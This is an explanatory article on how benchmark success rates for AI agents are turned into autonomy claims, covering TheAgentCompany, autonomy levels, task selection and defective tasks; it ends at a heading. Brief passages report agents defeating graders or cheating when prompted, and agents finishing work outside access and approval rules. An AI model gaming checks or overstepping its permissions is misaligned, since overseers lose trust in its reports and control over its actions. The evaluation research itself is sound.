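# Autonomy percentages for AI agents: what they measure and why they are hard to interpret

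## From a benchmark score to a claim of autonomy

An autonomy percentage is an estimate of how much of a body of work an AI agent can complete without a person's help. AI companies, academic groups and outside evaluators all publish such figures. Many come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. In December 2024, for instance, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues) reported that the best agent it tested could complete 24% of a set of office and programming tasks "autonomously". The 24% is the share of tasks the agent completed. Saying it completed them autonomously is a further claim, and how far that claim goes beyond that share depends on how the evaluators ran the test.

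### One task, from instruction to grade

An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using software tools and reacting to the results. The model itself, usually a large language model, only takes in text and images and produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions and turns its outputs into actions, such as running a command or clicking a link. Some writers call the scaffold a harness, which can be confused with an evaluation harness. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the latter term for the infrastructure that hosts the agent, tracks its steps and handles the grading.

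In this kind of work, evaluators always test a system, meaning a model together with its scaffold, its settings and its budget of steps, time or money. Usage varies a little, and *ParEvalLayer* (2026) defines "agent system" broadly enough to include the program that checks the answers.

The environment is everything the agent can inspect or change during a task. In TheAgentCompany, it is a fictional software start-up. The agent has a computer, isolated from the evaluators' machines, with a browser, a code editor and a command line. It can reach four internal websites: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for tracking tasks and RocketChat for messages. A language model plays each colleague on RocketChat, using a written profile that gives a name, a role and a list of responsibilities.

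One task has the agent manage a sprint, a short planned period of work, on a database project called RisingWave. The agent must move unfinished issues into the next sprint and message the people assigned to them. It must then run a script that measures code coverage (how much of the code the project's tests run), upload a summary report, and revise the report after comments from a simulated project manager.

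A run is one attempt by a system at one task. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the history so far and the latest observation, such as the contents of a web page or the output of a command. The model replies with an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the result becomes the next observation. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished or reaches a limit.

A grader, which can be a test, a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the run passed. Xu and colleagues divided each task into checkpoints worth a set number of points and wrote a program to grade each one. Most of these programs are short Python functions that check the state of the files and websites after the run. When a deliverable has no single correct form, like the sprint report, a language model marks it against a rubric. Graders can be wrong. Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, a later reimplementation,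 lists some that fail correct answers over small differences in formatting.

In the RisingWave run that Xu and colleagues describe, the agent moved the issues (2 of 2 points) and notified the right people (1 of 1). It copied the code repository but failed to run the coverage script (1 of 2). It completed neither the report (0 of 2) nor the revision (0 of 1). The agent scored 4 of 8 points in total, but the run failed because a task counts as fully completed only when every checkpoint passes.

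### The success rate as a fraction

The success rate is a simple fraction:

success rate = passed runs ÷ runs counted

For the best agent in the 2024 paper it was 42 ÷ 175, or 24.0%. Xu and colleagues also published a second figure for the same runs, which gives credit for unfinished work. Each task's partial score is

0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passed, otherwise 0)

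The RisingWave run therefore scores 0.5 × 4/8 + 0, or 25%. Half the credit for any task depends on finishing it. The best agent's partial score averaged 34.4% over all 175 tasks.

A third figure follows from these two. The 34.4% score is half the completion rate plus half the average share of checkpoint points earned. Half of 24.0 is 12.0, so the remaining 22.4 is half the checkpoint share, and the agent earned 44.8% of the available points on an average task. On the 133 tasks it failed to finish, it earned about 27%. All three percentages describe the same runs, but only the 24.0% is a share of tasks completed, and it is the only one that Xu and colleagues described with the word "autonomously".

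The numerator depends on what counts as a pass. TheAgentCompany requires an agent to pass every checkpoint in a task. *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work such as looking things up, comparing options and planning, requires an overall score of at least 85% and at least 3 on every component of the rubric. A looser rule would turn some failures into passes even if the agents did exactly the same work.

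The denominator needs closer checking, because evaluators can leave runs out of it. Suppose 50 runs out of 100 pass and 10 crash before the agent can start. The success rate is 50% if the crashes count as failures and about 56% if the evaluator drops them. Either choice can be reasonable, but a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which one the evaluator made. *RSIAgent* (2026) states that its results for OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks in desktop and web software, cover an offline subset of 82 of the 108 tasks and count one task with a failed setup as zero.

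Two figures in the same table can have different denominators. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a run counts as completed if the agent submits an answer before its budget runs out. The completion rate covers all runs, while the average score covers only completed runs. On one task the completion rate was 61.7%, so the average score for that task leaves out the other 38.3% of runs.

### TheAgentCompany and its later scores

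Xu and colleagues wanted tasks that resemble paid work. They began with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and estimated each occupation's economic weight by multiplying its number of workers by its median salary. They excluded jobs with a lot of physical labour, such as nursing, and chose a software company as the setting, which could also include management, finance and administration. The tasks came from O\*NET's lists, the team's own experience of the jobs, and brainstorming with language models. Twenty students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours building them.

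Of the 175 tasks, 69 are in software development, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science, 12 in finance and 8 in other areas. They tend to be straightforward because a program has to be able to grade them. Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to measure how human professionals would do on the same tasks, so there is no human score to compare with the 24.0%.

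The team ran every model in the same open-source scaffold, OpenHands. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed the most tasks, 24.0%, and averaged about 29 steps and \$6.34 per task. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash completed 11.4%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 8.6% and Amazon's Nova Pro 1.7%.

Other groups have since run newer models on the benchmark. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, 2025) added web search and a browser that can process screenshots to OpenHands. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) adapted the tasks for agents that call specialised software tools instead of using a browser. The most recent of these papers, *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), compared agents that had a command line with agents restricted to a fixed catalogue of tools.

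| Source | Model and means of acting | Tasks | Fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands | 175 | 24.0% |
| Soni and colleagues, June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, extended OpenHands | 175 | 33.1% |
| Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, October 2025 | GPT-5, browser | 175, adapted | 40.0% |
| Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, October 2025 | GPT-5, searching for its own tools | 175, adapted | 42.3% |
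| Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, given the tools each task needs | 175, adapted | 48.0% |
| Mak and colleagues, September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, fixed catalogue of tools | 174 | 24.1% |
| Mak and colleagues, September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, command line | 174 | 50.6% |

The best score has roughly doubled in under two years, though the rows are not strictly comparable. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues rewrote task descriptions and graders to suit their tools. Mak and colleagues used a different model, GPT-5, to play the simulated coworkers and fixed faults that had made those coworkers miss messages or end conversations early. With 174 tasks, the scores also carry considerable statistical noise, and the 95% confidence interval around the 50.6% runs from 43.1% to 58.0%. Mak and colleagues also report a "score" of 69.4% for the same agent, but they calculate it from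 checkpoints without the bonus for finishing, so it is more comparable to the 44.8% derived above than to the published 34.4%.

AI agents have scored higher on other workplace benchmarks than the 50% reached on TheAgentCompany. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 43% of WorkBench's tasks in 2024 and that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 96.2% of the 690 tasks. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on EverydayBench, which dates from November 2026, with 54.55%. Someone stating the share of office work that AI agents can do could therefore cite 50%, 55% or 98%, all of which are accurate benchmark scores.

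### Five premises

A success rate describes past runs on a particular set of tasks. Claiming autonomy means asserting more broadly that a system can do a certain share of a kind of work by itself. Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar step as a chain of inferences from a score to a capability, and from the capability to real-world usefulness and safe deployment. For autonomy percentages, it helps to divide the step differently because the claim also concerns who did the work.

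The argument from "the system passed X% of runs" to "the system can do X% of this work by itself" depends on five premises. If any of them is false, the percentage may still be a correct count, but the conclusion no longer follows, and the true share could be higher or lower.

1. The tasks represent the work that the claim names. Someone who cites TheAgentCompany as evidence about "office work" takes its 175 tasks to stand for office work in kind, in difficulty and in proportion. The premise concerns the choice of tasks, whatever the agent's score on them.

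2. A pass means that the work is complete. A grader sees traces of the work, such as a file in a folder or a message in a channel. The premise is that when those traces satisfy the grader, the person who asked for the work would have what they asked for, and that when they do not, something is missing.

3. The system in the test is the system in the claim. The 24.0% belongs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside version 0.14.2 of OpenHands, with that scaffold's tools and limits. A claim about "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", or about "AI agents", carries the result over to systems with other parts.

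4. Success would recur. "Passed" refers to particular runs, while "can do" is also about the next ones. The premise is that the system would pass again on the tasks it has passed, and would keep up about the same rate on new tasks of the same kind.

5. People did none of the work that the claim credits to the agent. Somebody always writes the instruction and prepares the environment, and the premise allows for that. It rules out interventions that the count treats as the agent's own work: a person's correction, hint, decision or repair during the run. Questions to the simulated colleagues in TheAgentCompany do not fall under this heading, since a language model answers them and asking them is part of the task.

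## Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is how far a system decides and acts without a person's help or approval. Help can be a hint, a missing fact, a correction or a repair. Approval is a person's agreement to a step the system has already chosen. If a system needs neither between receiving the instruction and stopping work, it has worked fully autonomously, even if the result is useless.

Researchers define autonomy in slightly different ways. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses "decision autonomy", a system's ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the literature and finds that researchers grade autonomy by the agent's tasks,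 the agent's role or the user's role. It also observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so the same number often has to represent both autonomy and capability.

### What autonomy is not

Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can complete. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs continuously in the background without supervision but can only call a calculator. It has high autonomy but little capability. A much more capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a later paper on software for regulated settings, makes the same distinction and uses "agency" for what an agent's tools let it do.

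Lassiter and Bent define reliability as consistent performance over time and across repetitions. A system that works alone may pass a task one day and fail it the next, with no change in its autonomy. But reliability affects how much autonomy people should grant. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are costly and hard to spot.

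Running time is also a poor guide, since a fast model may finish in ten minutes what a slow one does in an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of deployed agents, calls the length of uninterrupted work an "imperfect proxy" for autonomy. The time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task difficulty, based on how long human experts take, rather than how long the agent runs.

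Permission covers the files and tools a system is allowed to use and the steps it is allowed to take without asking, while autonomy concerns the steps it actually takes without asking. A system might have permission to delete a file and still check first, or it might delete the file without permission.

### Five levels, defined by the user's role

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by what the user does. They illustrate the levels with one request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and computer are the same at every level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's web edition of the essay, follows the example through all five levels.

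| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | The whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both edit the plan and divide the tasks between them | The user can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks which topics to pursue | The user can comment, pause the work and request changes |
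| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | The user can resolve obstacles and approve or reject steps |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The levels describe who plans, who decides and who can step in, which a success rate doesn't measure. Two systems could each pass 60% of the same tasks even though one, at level 2, needs a person working alongside it and the other, at level 4, needs someone only to answer an occasional message.

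The differences between levels can be small. The level 4 agent proposes a bullet-pointed format and waits for confirmation before writing its report, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. Each agent sends one message, so counting messages would not distinguish the two levels. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI. An agent that constantly consults a second model therefore has low autonomy in their framework, even if no person takes part. An autonomy percentage usually concerns human involvement, so evaluators who borrow the levels need to say whether the user is a person or an AI.

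### Inspecting the code

Cihon and colleagues measure autonomy without running the agent, since test runs cost money and can cause harm. They read the orchestration code, the part of the scaffold that routes the model's inputs and outputs, and score five attributes as showing lower, middle or higher autonomy.

Two of the attributes concern impact. The "actions" score rises as the agent goes from conversation only, to using a fixed set of tools, to running arbitrary code. The "environment" score rises as the agent gains access to the internet and to the machine it runs on. The other three concern oversight: whether the sequence of interactions has a fixed limit, whether the agent consults a person, and whether anyone can observe what it does. In AutoGen, the open-source framework under study, a single line of code sets human input to one of three values. "Always" makes the agent seek input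 after every step, "terminate" lets it continue until someone tells it to stop, and "never" means it does not wait for a person.

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Seven received the highest autonomy score for human involvement, and eight received the highest score for actions. The researchers' overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to trace.

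Unlike a success rate, code inspection shows what could happen and who could prevent it, before the agent has attempted any task. But the impact scores measure something closer to what Feng and colleagues call agency, and only the oversight scores bear directly on autonomy as defined here. Even the oversight scores can be hard to assign. Cihon and colleagues say that two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one sub-agent that requires a person and others that run without one, yet Dream Team received the highest autonomy score for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest. Feng and colleagues add that code alone does not show how an agent and its user interact once work begins.

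### Autonomy as the hardest work an agent can do

A third approach keeps the success rate and adds a scale of difficulty. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 43 benchmarks to US occupations, then used records of agents' runs to measure what they call autonomy levels. They define autonomy as the extent to which a system can complete a task without direct human intervention, and in practice they measure it as the most complex work the system completes at an acceptable success rate.

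The calculation starts with the log of an agent's clicks and commands. An automated procedure groups these actions into steps that each serve a goal, and groups small steps into larger ones. Switching between colour themes, for example, might be part of editing a document's layout. The complexity of a piece of work is the number of smallest steps it contains. Wang and colleagues then calculate the success rate SR(k) for all work of complexity k, choose a minimum acceptable rate H, and take

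autonomy level = the largest k for which SR(k) ≥ H

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95%, 90%, 84%, 71%, 82% and 60% of work at complexities 1 to 6. If the threshold H is 80%, its autonomy level is 5, even though it falls below the threshold at complexity 4. If H is 85%, its level is 2. Reports of an autonomy level therefore need to include the threshold and, preferably, the success rate at every complexity.

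Wang and colleagues prefer counting steps to using human completion time, which depends on people's ability as well as the task. To check the scale, they had a language model compare pairs of tasks from adjacent levels. The model rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. This supports the ordering, though people might have judged some pairs differently.

The curve shows where an agent's success begins to fall, which an overall success rate does not show. In software engineering, where agents have had the most attention, Wang and colleagues found that success dropped sharply as complexity rose. But the formula does not include human involvement, so the level would be the same if a user had approved every step of every run. Wang and colleagues also describe the level as a "capability boundary", which is a better name for it.

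Their advice for using the curve illustrates the difference. When an agent falls below the threshold on a task such as implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm, they recommend splitting the task into simpler parts. A language model can do the splitting. If the user does it instead, the agent may succeed more often, but a person has taken over some of the planning.

### Four hard cases

In a standard benchmark, the system gets a full instruction, works alone and is graded on the final result. Four cases show how much this setup leaves out.

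In many benchmarks, an agent cannot ask one needed question and then succeed, because nobody is there to answer. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) says that SWE-bench, a widely used test of fixing software faults, is traditionally run with interaction disabled. If an agent stops to ask anyway, the work is left unfinished and the grader records a failure.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this can matter. They removed or blurred parts of the instructions for 48 tasks and left agents' questions unanswered. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions but only 12.5% when the instructions omitted the goal. They then replaced the result of every run containing a question with the same system's average on the fully specified task, which raised the 12.5% to 36.6%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that an answer would supply everything missing and that the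 agent would use it well. Even so, many of the failures came from agents that had stopped to ask a sensible question.

If someone does answer the agent's question, the run is slightly less autonomous by the definition above, because a person has supplied a decision. It should not count towards an unassisted success rate, the share of tasks completed with no intervention. But the agent asked because the instruction was incomplete, as a good employee would have. Evaluators can report such runs separately from those in which a person corrected a mistake by the agent.

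**The agent never asks and guesses wrongly.** This run also scores zero, like one in which the agent asks and gets no reply. The guessing agent acted more autonomously, because it made a choice that belonged to the user. A lucky guess would have passed. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) object in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that standard benchmarks give a lucky guess the same score as checking first.

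Trinh and colleagues built 300 tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information and gave agents a tool for asking about it. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.7% of them when it had all the information from the start and 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. A task counted as passed if any of three attempts succeeded. These results show that a high score on complete instructions is a poor guide to whether an agent will notice when it needs help. The size of the drop does not measure how often wrong guesses spoil ordinary work, because the team chose gaps that agents could not fill by guessing or searching.

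Asking about everything doesn't solve the problem either. Trinh and colleagues score questions by combining recall, the share of gaps the agent resolves, with precision, the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant, scores 14.5%.

If an agent works for six hours and fails, its standard score is zero, unless the benchmark gives partial credit for checkpoints. Running time does not affect the score. Many tests would not allow such a long run; Huang and colleagues stopped each run after 300 seconds. A measure of uninterrupted running time would rank this agent highly. The agent did work with high autonomy, but that is not evidence that it can do the task.

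When an agent could finish a task alone but must seek approval, its score depends on whether the test enforces the approval requirement. If the requirement is off, the agent passes, but the score is for a system that its users will never run. If the requirement is on and nobody is available to approve, the agent waits until time runs out and fails. Neither result is accurate for an agent that can do all the work but needs one approval.

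*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) offers a way to report both autonomy and capability. Its measure, TCR@k, is the task completion rate when people may intervene at most k times, by approving actions that a security policy would otherwise block. Suppose an agent finishes 40 of 100 tasks with no approvals, another 25 with one approval and another 15 with two or more. TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 65%, and the rate with unlimited approvals is 80%. The paper equates the unlimited rate with pure task-solving capability and with the rate that benchmarks such as AgentDojo report. Describing this agent as "80% autonomous" would double the share of tasks it could finish without approval.

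A completion score can also hide the opposite fault, where an agent doesn't seek approval it needs. Huang and colleagues graded completion separately from compliance with rules on access, approval and permitted actions. When they made those rules ambiguous, agents completed the work in 72.3% of runs but did so within the rules in only 33.7%. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests agents on 516 tasks in which they must clarify a request, report that it is impossible or obtain approval. The best system succeeded on 48.6%.

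### A design choice or a property to measure?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice. In their example, one model with one set of tools operates at five levels of autonomy, so capability alone cannot determine the level. Treating autonomy as a choice also makes developers answerable for it, since they cannot present high autonomy as an unavoidable result of better models. An experiment by Huang and colleagues gives some support to the view that autonomy depends on design. They ran the same five models in four scaffolds and found that agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of underspecified runs in one scaffold, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the others.

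An agent may not behave as its developer designed it to. In *Ambig-SWE*, models did not ask questions unless the prompt explicitly told them to. An agent designed to seek approval for consequential actions also has to recognise which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem.

That is the main reason to measure autonomy as well. Anthropic describes it as something that emerges from the model, the user and the product together, so tests before release cannot fully establish it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) proposes a score based on how often a system takes the initiative and how far it depends on outside decisions during a task. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on agents for chemistry, suggests a simpler ratio:

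mandatory human-intervention rate = mandatory human checks ÷ consequential decisions

A workflow with 4 compulsory checks and 20 consequential decisions has a check rate of 20%. This rate can distinguish between two systems at the same nominal autonomy level, but it does not count unplanned rescues, and someone has to decide which decisions are consequential.

Defenders of the design view can reply that measured autonomy depends partly on the user. A nervous user who interrupts often will make the same system look less autonomous than a relaxed one. The choice of tasks matters too, as Feng and colleagues' own proposal for testing autonomy shows. In the "assisted evaluation" described in the Knight First Amendment Institute edition, an agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success threshold, the user helps, first with approvals and then with advice, until it succeeds.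 The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. Harder tasks or a higher threshold would lower that level even if the design stayed the same, so the test still partly measures capability.

An autonomy percentage is better based on measurement, because "completed autonomously" describes particular runs, and only a record of what people did in those runs can support it. Evaluators still need to publish the approval settings, because a test with approvals switched off doesn't show how the system behaves when it has to ask for approval.

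## Which tasks are counted

An agent's score depends on the task mix, meaning the proportions of different kinds and difficulties of task in the set. For example, an agent that passes 80% of short tasks and 20% of long ones scores 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62% on a benchmark with 70% short tasks and 30% long ones. With the proportions reversed, the same agent scores 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38%.

Any overall success rate is a weighted average of this sort:

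success rate = the sum, over every kind of task, of (its share of the set × the success rate on it)

If an evaluator publishes the rate for each kind of task, readers can weight those rates by the proportions in their own work. An office with equal numbers of short and long tasks could expect 50% from this agent. Readers can't do this calculation with only an overall score, and reweighting can't make up for kinds of work that the benchmark leaves out. Evaluators usually classify tasks as short or long by how much time a person needs for them, which is hard to measure.

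The mix of tasks can also change which system ranks first. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 362 questions that an agent can answer only by searching a large collection of workplace documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 59.4% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 54.7%. But on the 129 questions about finance, law and technology, GPT-5.5 got 59.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 47.3%. This subset favours GPT-5.5 as much as possible, because it combines the only three domains where GPT-5.5 did better. Still, a benchmark limited to those domains would have seemed reasonable, and it would have ranked GPT-5.5 above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

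### Which occupations the benchmarks cover

Wang and colleagues mapped their 43 benchmarks to occupations to see how closely the tasks resemble the US labour market. They chose interactive benchmarks in which at least some tasks correspond to real work, and these contain 72,342 tasks. They built two classifications from the O\*NET occupational database. One divides work into 23 job families, then into occupations and their duties. The other contains 41 skills, such as getting information or working with computers.

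GPT-5, a language model, read the instruction for each task and chose every job family and skill the task involved. To save money, the team mapped a sample of 10,288 tasks, drawing from each large benchmark until further tasks added little new. People checked 90 of the results, and agreement was about 90%. The team then compared the distribution of tasks with employment and pay across 1,016 occupations.

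The great majority of benchmark tasks belong to the "computer and mathematical" job family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment, and most of them are programming. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, architecture and engineering for 0.7%, and legal work for 0.3%, even though Wang and colleagues estimate that between 70% and 88% of the work in these fields is digital. The benchmarks mostly test getting information and working with computers. They rarely test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

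The 43 benchmarks together cover 13 of the 23 job families in the domain classification (56.5%), and TheAgentCompany covers 7 (30.4%). This measure is generous, because one task is enough for a family to count as covered. The percentages for each field are rough, since they depend on which benchmarks the team picked and how many tasks it drew from each. For example, the team used 300 of WorkArena's 16,833 tasks but all 54 of GitTaskBench's. However, sampling choices are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for management.

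An average over these benchmarks would therefore mostly measure programming ability. It is unknown whether it would overstate or understate what agents can do across the economy, because the benchmarks include too few management or law tasks to show how agents perform in those fields.

A benchmark that names an occupation may test only a small part of it. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports a score of 0.88 for economists, based on tasks that cover 2 of the 10 work activities relevant to that job. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) examine a task from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations. The model takes the role of a federal grants manager and has to build a tool for assessing how risky an applicant is, which Hua and colleagues classify as design work. The task doesn't include inspecting real applications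 with the tool or keeping records of the results, which are also part of the job.

### How designers choose tasks

Benchmark designers rarely draw tasks at random from a job. Many choose tasks because current models fail them, which leaves room for improvement. For example, Terminal-Bench is a series of benchmarks in which agents work through a computer's command line. The call for contributions to version 3.0 asked for 100 tasks that the best models would solve at most 30% of the time. When version 3.0 came out in July 2026, it had 74 tasks, and the best score Terminal-Bench reported was 34.4%. That score is close to the target, so it largely reflects the difficulty the designers were aiming for. Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0 and 83.8% on version 2.1.

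*APEX-Accounting* (2026) describes a similar choice. Leading models scored too high on its pool of 599 candidate tasks for the results to separate one model from another, so the designers ran three of those models and kept the ten groups of tasks with the lowest scores.

Guo and colleagues measured how this kind of filter affects scores. They removed every question that three models all answered correctly, then gave 102 of the removed questions to two other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92.2% of them correctly and GLM-5.1 answered 95.1%, compared with 59.4% and 50.0% on the questions that stayed in the benchmark. The filter lowers scores by an amount that depends on how many questions it removes. If Guo and colleagues had removed as many questions as they kept, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored about 76% on the unfiltered set.

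Some benchmarks filter out hard tasks instead. *Drift-Bench* (2026) tests how agents cope with faulty instructions, so it needs tasks that models can do when the instructions are sound. It includes only tasks that at least two of three reference models had solved. On one group of operating-system tasks, the three models averaged 32% before filtering. Filtering alone raised their average on those same runs to at least 67%, because each remaining task had been solved by at least two of the three models.

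The need for automatic grading also limits which tasks are counted. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a set of 233 tasks from 22 existing benchmarks, first excluded tasks without a reliable scorer. Every question in AGORA has a single number as its answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks concentrate on programming largely because tests can check the result. Choosing tasks this way probably raises scores somewhat, because tasks that a program can check tend to be straightforward, like those in TheAgentCompany. It may also lower scores, because a program may accept only one exact outcome where a manager would accept several. It is not known which effect is larger.

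Most benchmark tasks need little background knowledge of a particular workplace. An employee knows where the files are and which version to trust, whereas an agent in a benchmark usually receives the right material. Hua and colleagues note that selecting the documents in advance does part of the task for the agent. Guo and colleagues tested this with 104 questions. GPT-5.5 answered 54.8% when it received only the documents for the relevant field. When they put all eight fields' collections into one unlabelled folder, it answered 38.5%, although the evidence it needed was still there. With the collections in separate labelled folders, it answered 56.7%. Preselecting the material can therefore raise a score considerably, but mainly relative to a workplace where the files are disorganised.

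Designers also prefer fully specified tasks. *APEX-Accounting* excluded 24 tasks in which the model should have refused or asked for clarification, partly because those tasks would have needed a person to respond. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) redesigns tasks that turn out to have several reasonable solutions. Fully specified tasks make grading fairer, but they raise scores relative to work in which requests arrive incomplete. The effect could be large, since agents' scores fell far in HiL-Bench when they had to find out for themselves what was missing.

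Benchmark designers lower scores when they choose tasks that models fail, and raise them when they supply background information and complete instructions. Nobody has measured these effects together on one benchmark, so there is no reason to assume they cancel out. Figures from deployed agents avoid some of these choices, but they still depend on which tasks users decide to hand over.

### Impossible and defective tasks

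A search for tasks that models fail can also select tasks that nobody could pass. A missing file or a server that never starts produces the same 0% as a problem that is too hard for the models. If a share d of the tasks is impossible, no agent can score above 1 − d, and an agent that scores s has passed s ÷ (1 − d) of the possible tasks. For example, if 20% of the tasks are impossible, an agent that scores 60% has passed 75% of the possible ones.

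Excluding impossible tasks can raise an agent's percentage considerably. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) tested 12 agents on 48 tasks in computer science research. The best, Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code scaffold, passed 28 tasks, or 58%. All 12 agents failed the same 16 tasks. If those 16 were impossible, the best agent would have passed 28 of 32 possible tasks, or 88%. It is unlikely that all 16 were impossible, because every task had an existing solution. The designers made each task by deleting a paper's contribution from its code, then used the deleted code as the standard to reach.

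Another check is to have people attempt the tasks. Of the 362 questions in AGORA, 56 were not answered correctly by any model. Guo and colleagues gave 40 questions to graduate researchers, who answered 82.5% correctly, compared with 60.0% for the best model. The researchers then worked through the reference solutions and confirmed all 40 answers.

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, September 2026) is the most detailed study of unsolved tasks so far. It uses the records of how contributors and reviewers built Terminal-Bench 3.0, which cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials. Of those trials, 21,219 were ordinary attempts by agents. In another 4,668, the prompt told the agent to pass by any available route, including cheating. The rest were controls: 1,605 runs of the task author's own solution, to see whether the grader would accept it, and 1,309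 runs that submitted nothing, to see whether the grader would reject them.

For 125 tasks, no ordinary attempt passed. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues ran a series of checks on each of these tasks, stopping at the first that applied.

| Check, in order | Tasks | What the zero means |
|---|---|---|
| The author's own solution fails | 14 | The task or its grader needs repair |
| At least half of the agents' failures come from the infrastructure | 8 | Agents had little chance to try the task |
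| There is firm evidence that agents can pass by defeating the grader | 4 | The task needs a new design |
| The author's solution ran at least once and always passed | 78 | The task may really be too hard for these agents |
| None of the above | 21 | Nobody has shown that the task is solvable |

A leaderboard would show 0% for both the iron-codex and pipeline-tied-weights tasks, but for different reasons. Agents tried iron-codex 33 times without success. The task author's solution passed, and a typical failed attempt produced about 275,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so the agents had evidently worked at the problem. All 18 attempts at pipeline-tied-weights ended in an infrastructure failure before any real work began.

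The 78 surviving tasks are labeled "certified-unsolved candidates", but the evidence for that label varies. For 53 of them, the author's solution had run only once. Even if that solution passes, the grader might reject a different correct one, or agents might have failed at something other than the part of the task that was meant to be hard. Judgments about contested runs are also imperfect, as an automatic panel agreed with human labels in 41 of 53 cases.

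Removing these tasks would have a modest effect on an agent's overall score. If an agent passed 30% of all 639 tasks, removing the 26 with an identified defect would raise its score to 31.3%, and also removing the 21 unresolved tasks would raise it to 32.4%. Defects matter far more for claims about the limits of what agents can do, such as "there are 125 tasks that no agent can do", because 47 of those 125 tasks are defective or unresolved and so don't support the claim.

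These proportions do not apply to the 74 tasks in the released benchmark, because the records include submissions that reviewers rejected. Tasks rejected as too easy had an average pass rate of 64%, compared with 17% for ambiguous tasks and 18% for those with broken or unpredictable set-ups. Many genuinely hard tasks have pass rates in the same range as the faulty ones, so a designer who keeps whatever agents fail will keep faulty tasks too. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) warns that pressure to produce tasks quickly makes this worse, because the checking logic often gets too little adversarial review. Bercovich reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench and is also one of the study's authors.

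Defective tasks can raise a score as well as lower it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. If models could not pass any of the broken tasks, the highest possible score would be about 70%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. At least 10 percentage points of that score must therefore have come from broken tasks. One reason is that some of the tests check too little and accept incomplete work. Dividing a score by the share of sound tasks would therefore give the wrong correction for this benchmark.

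### More variety and more difficulty

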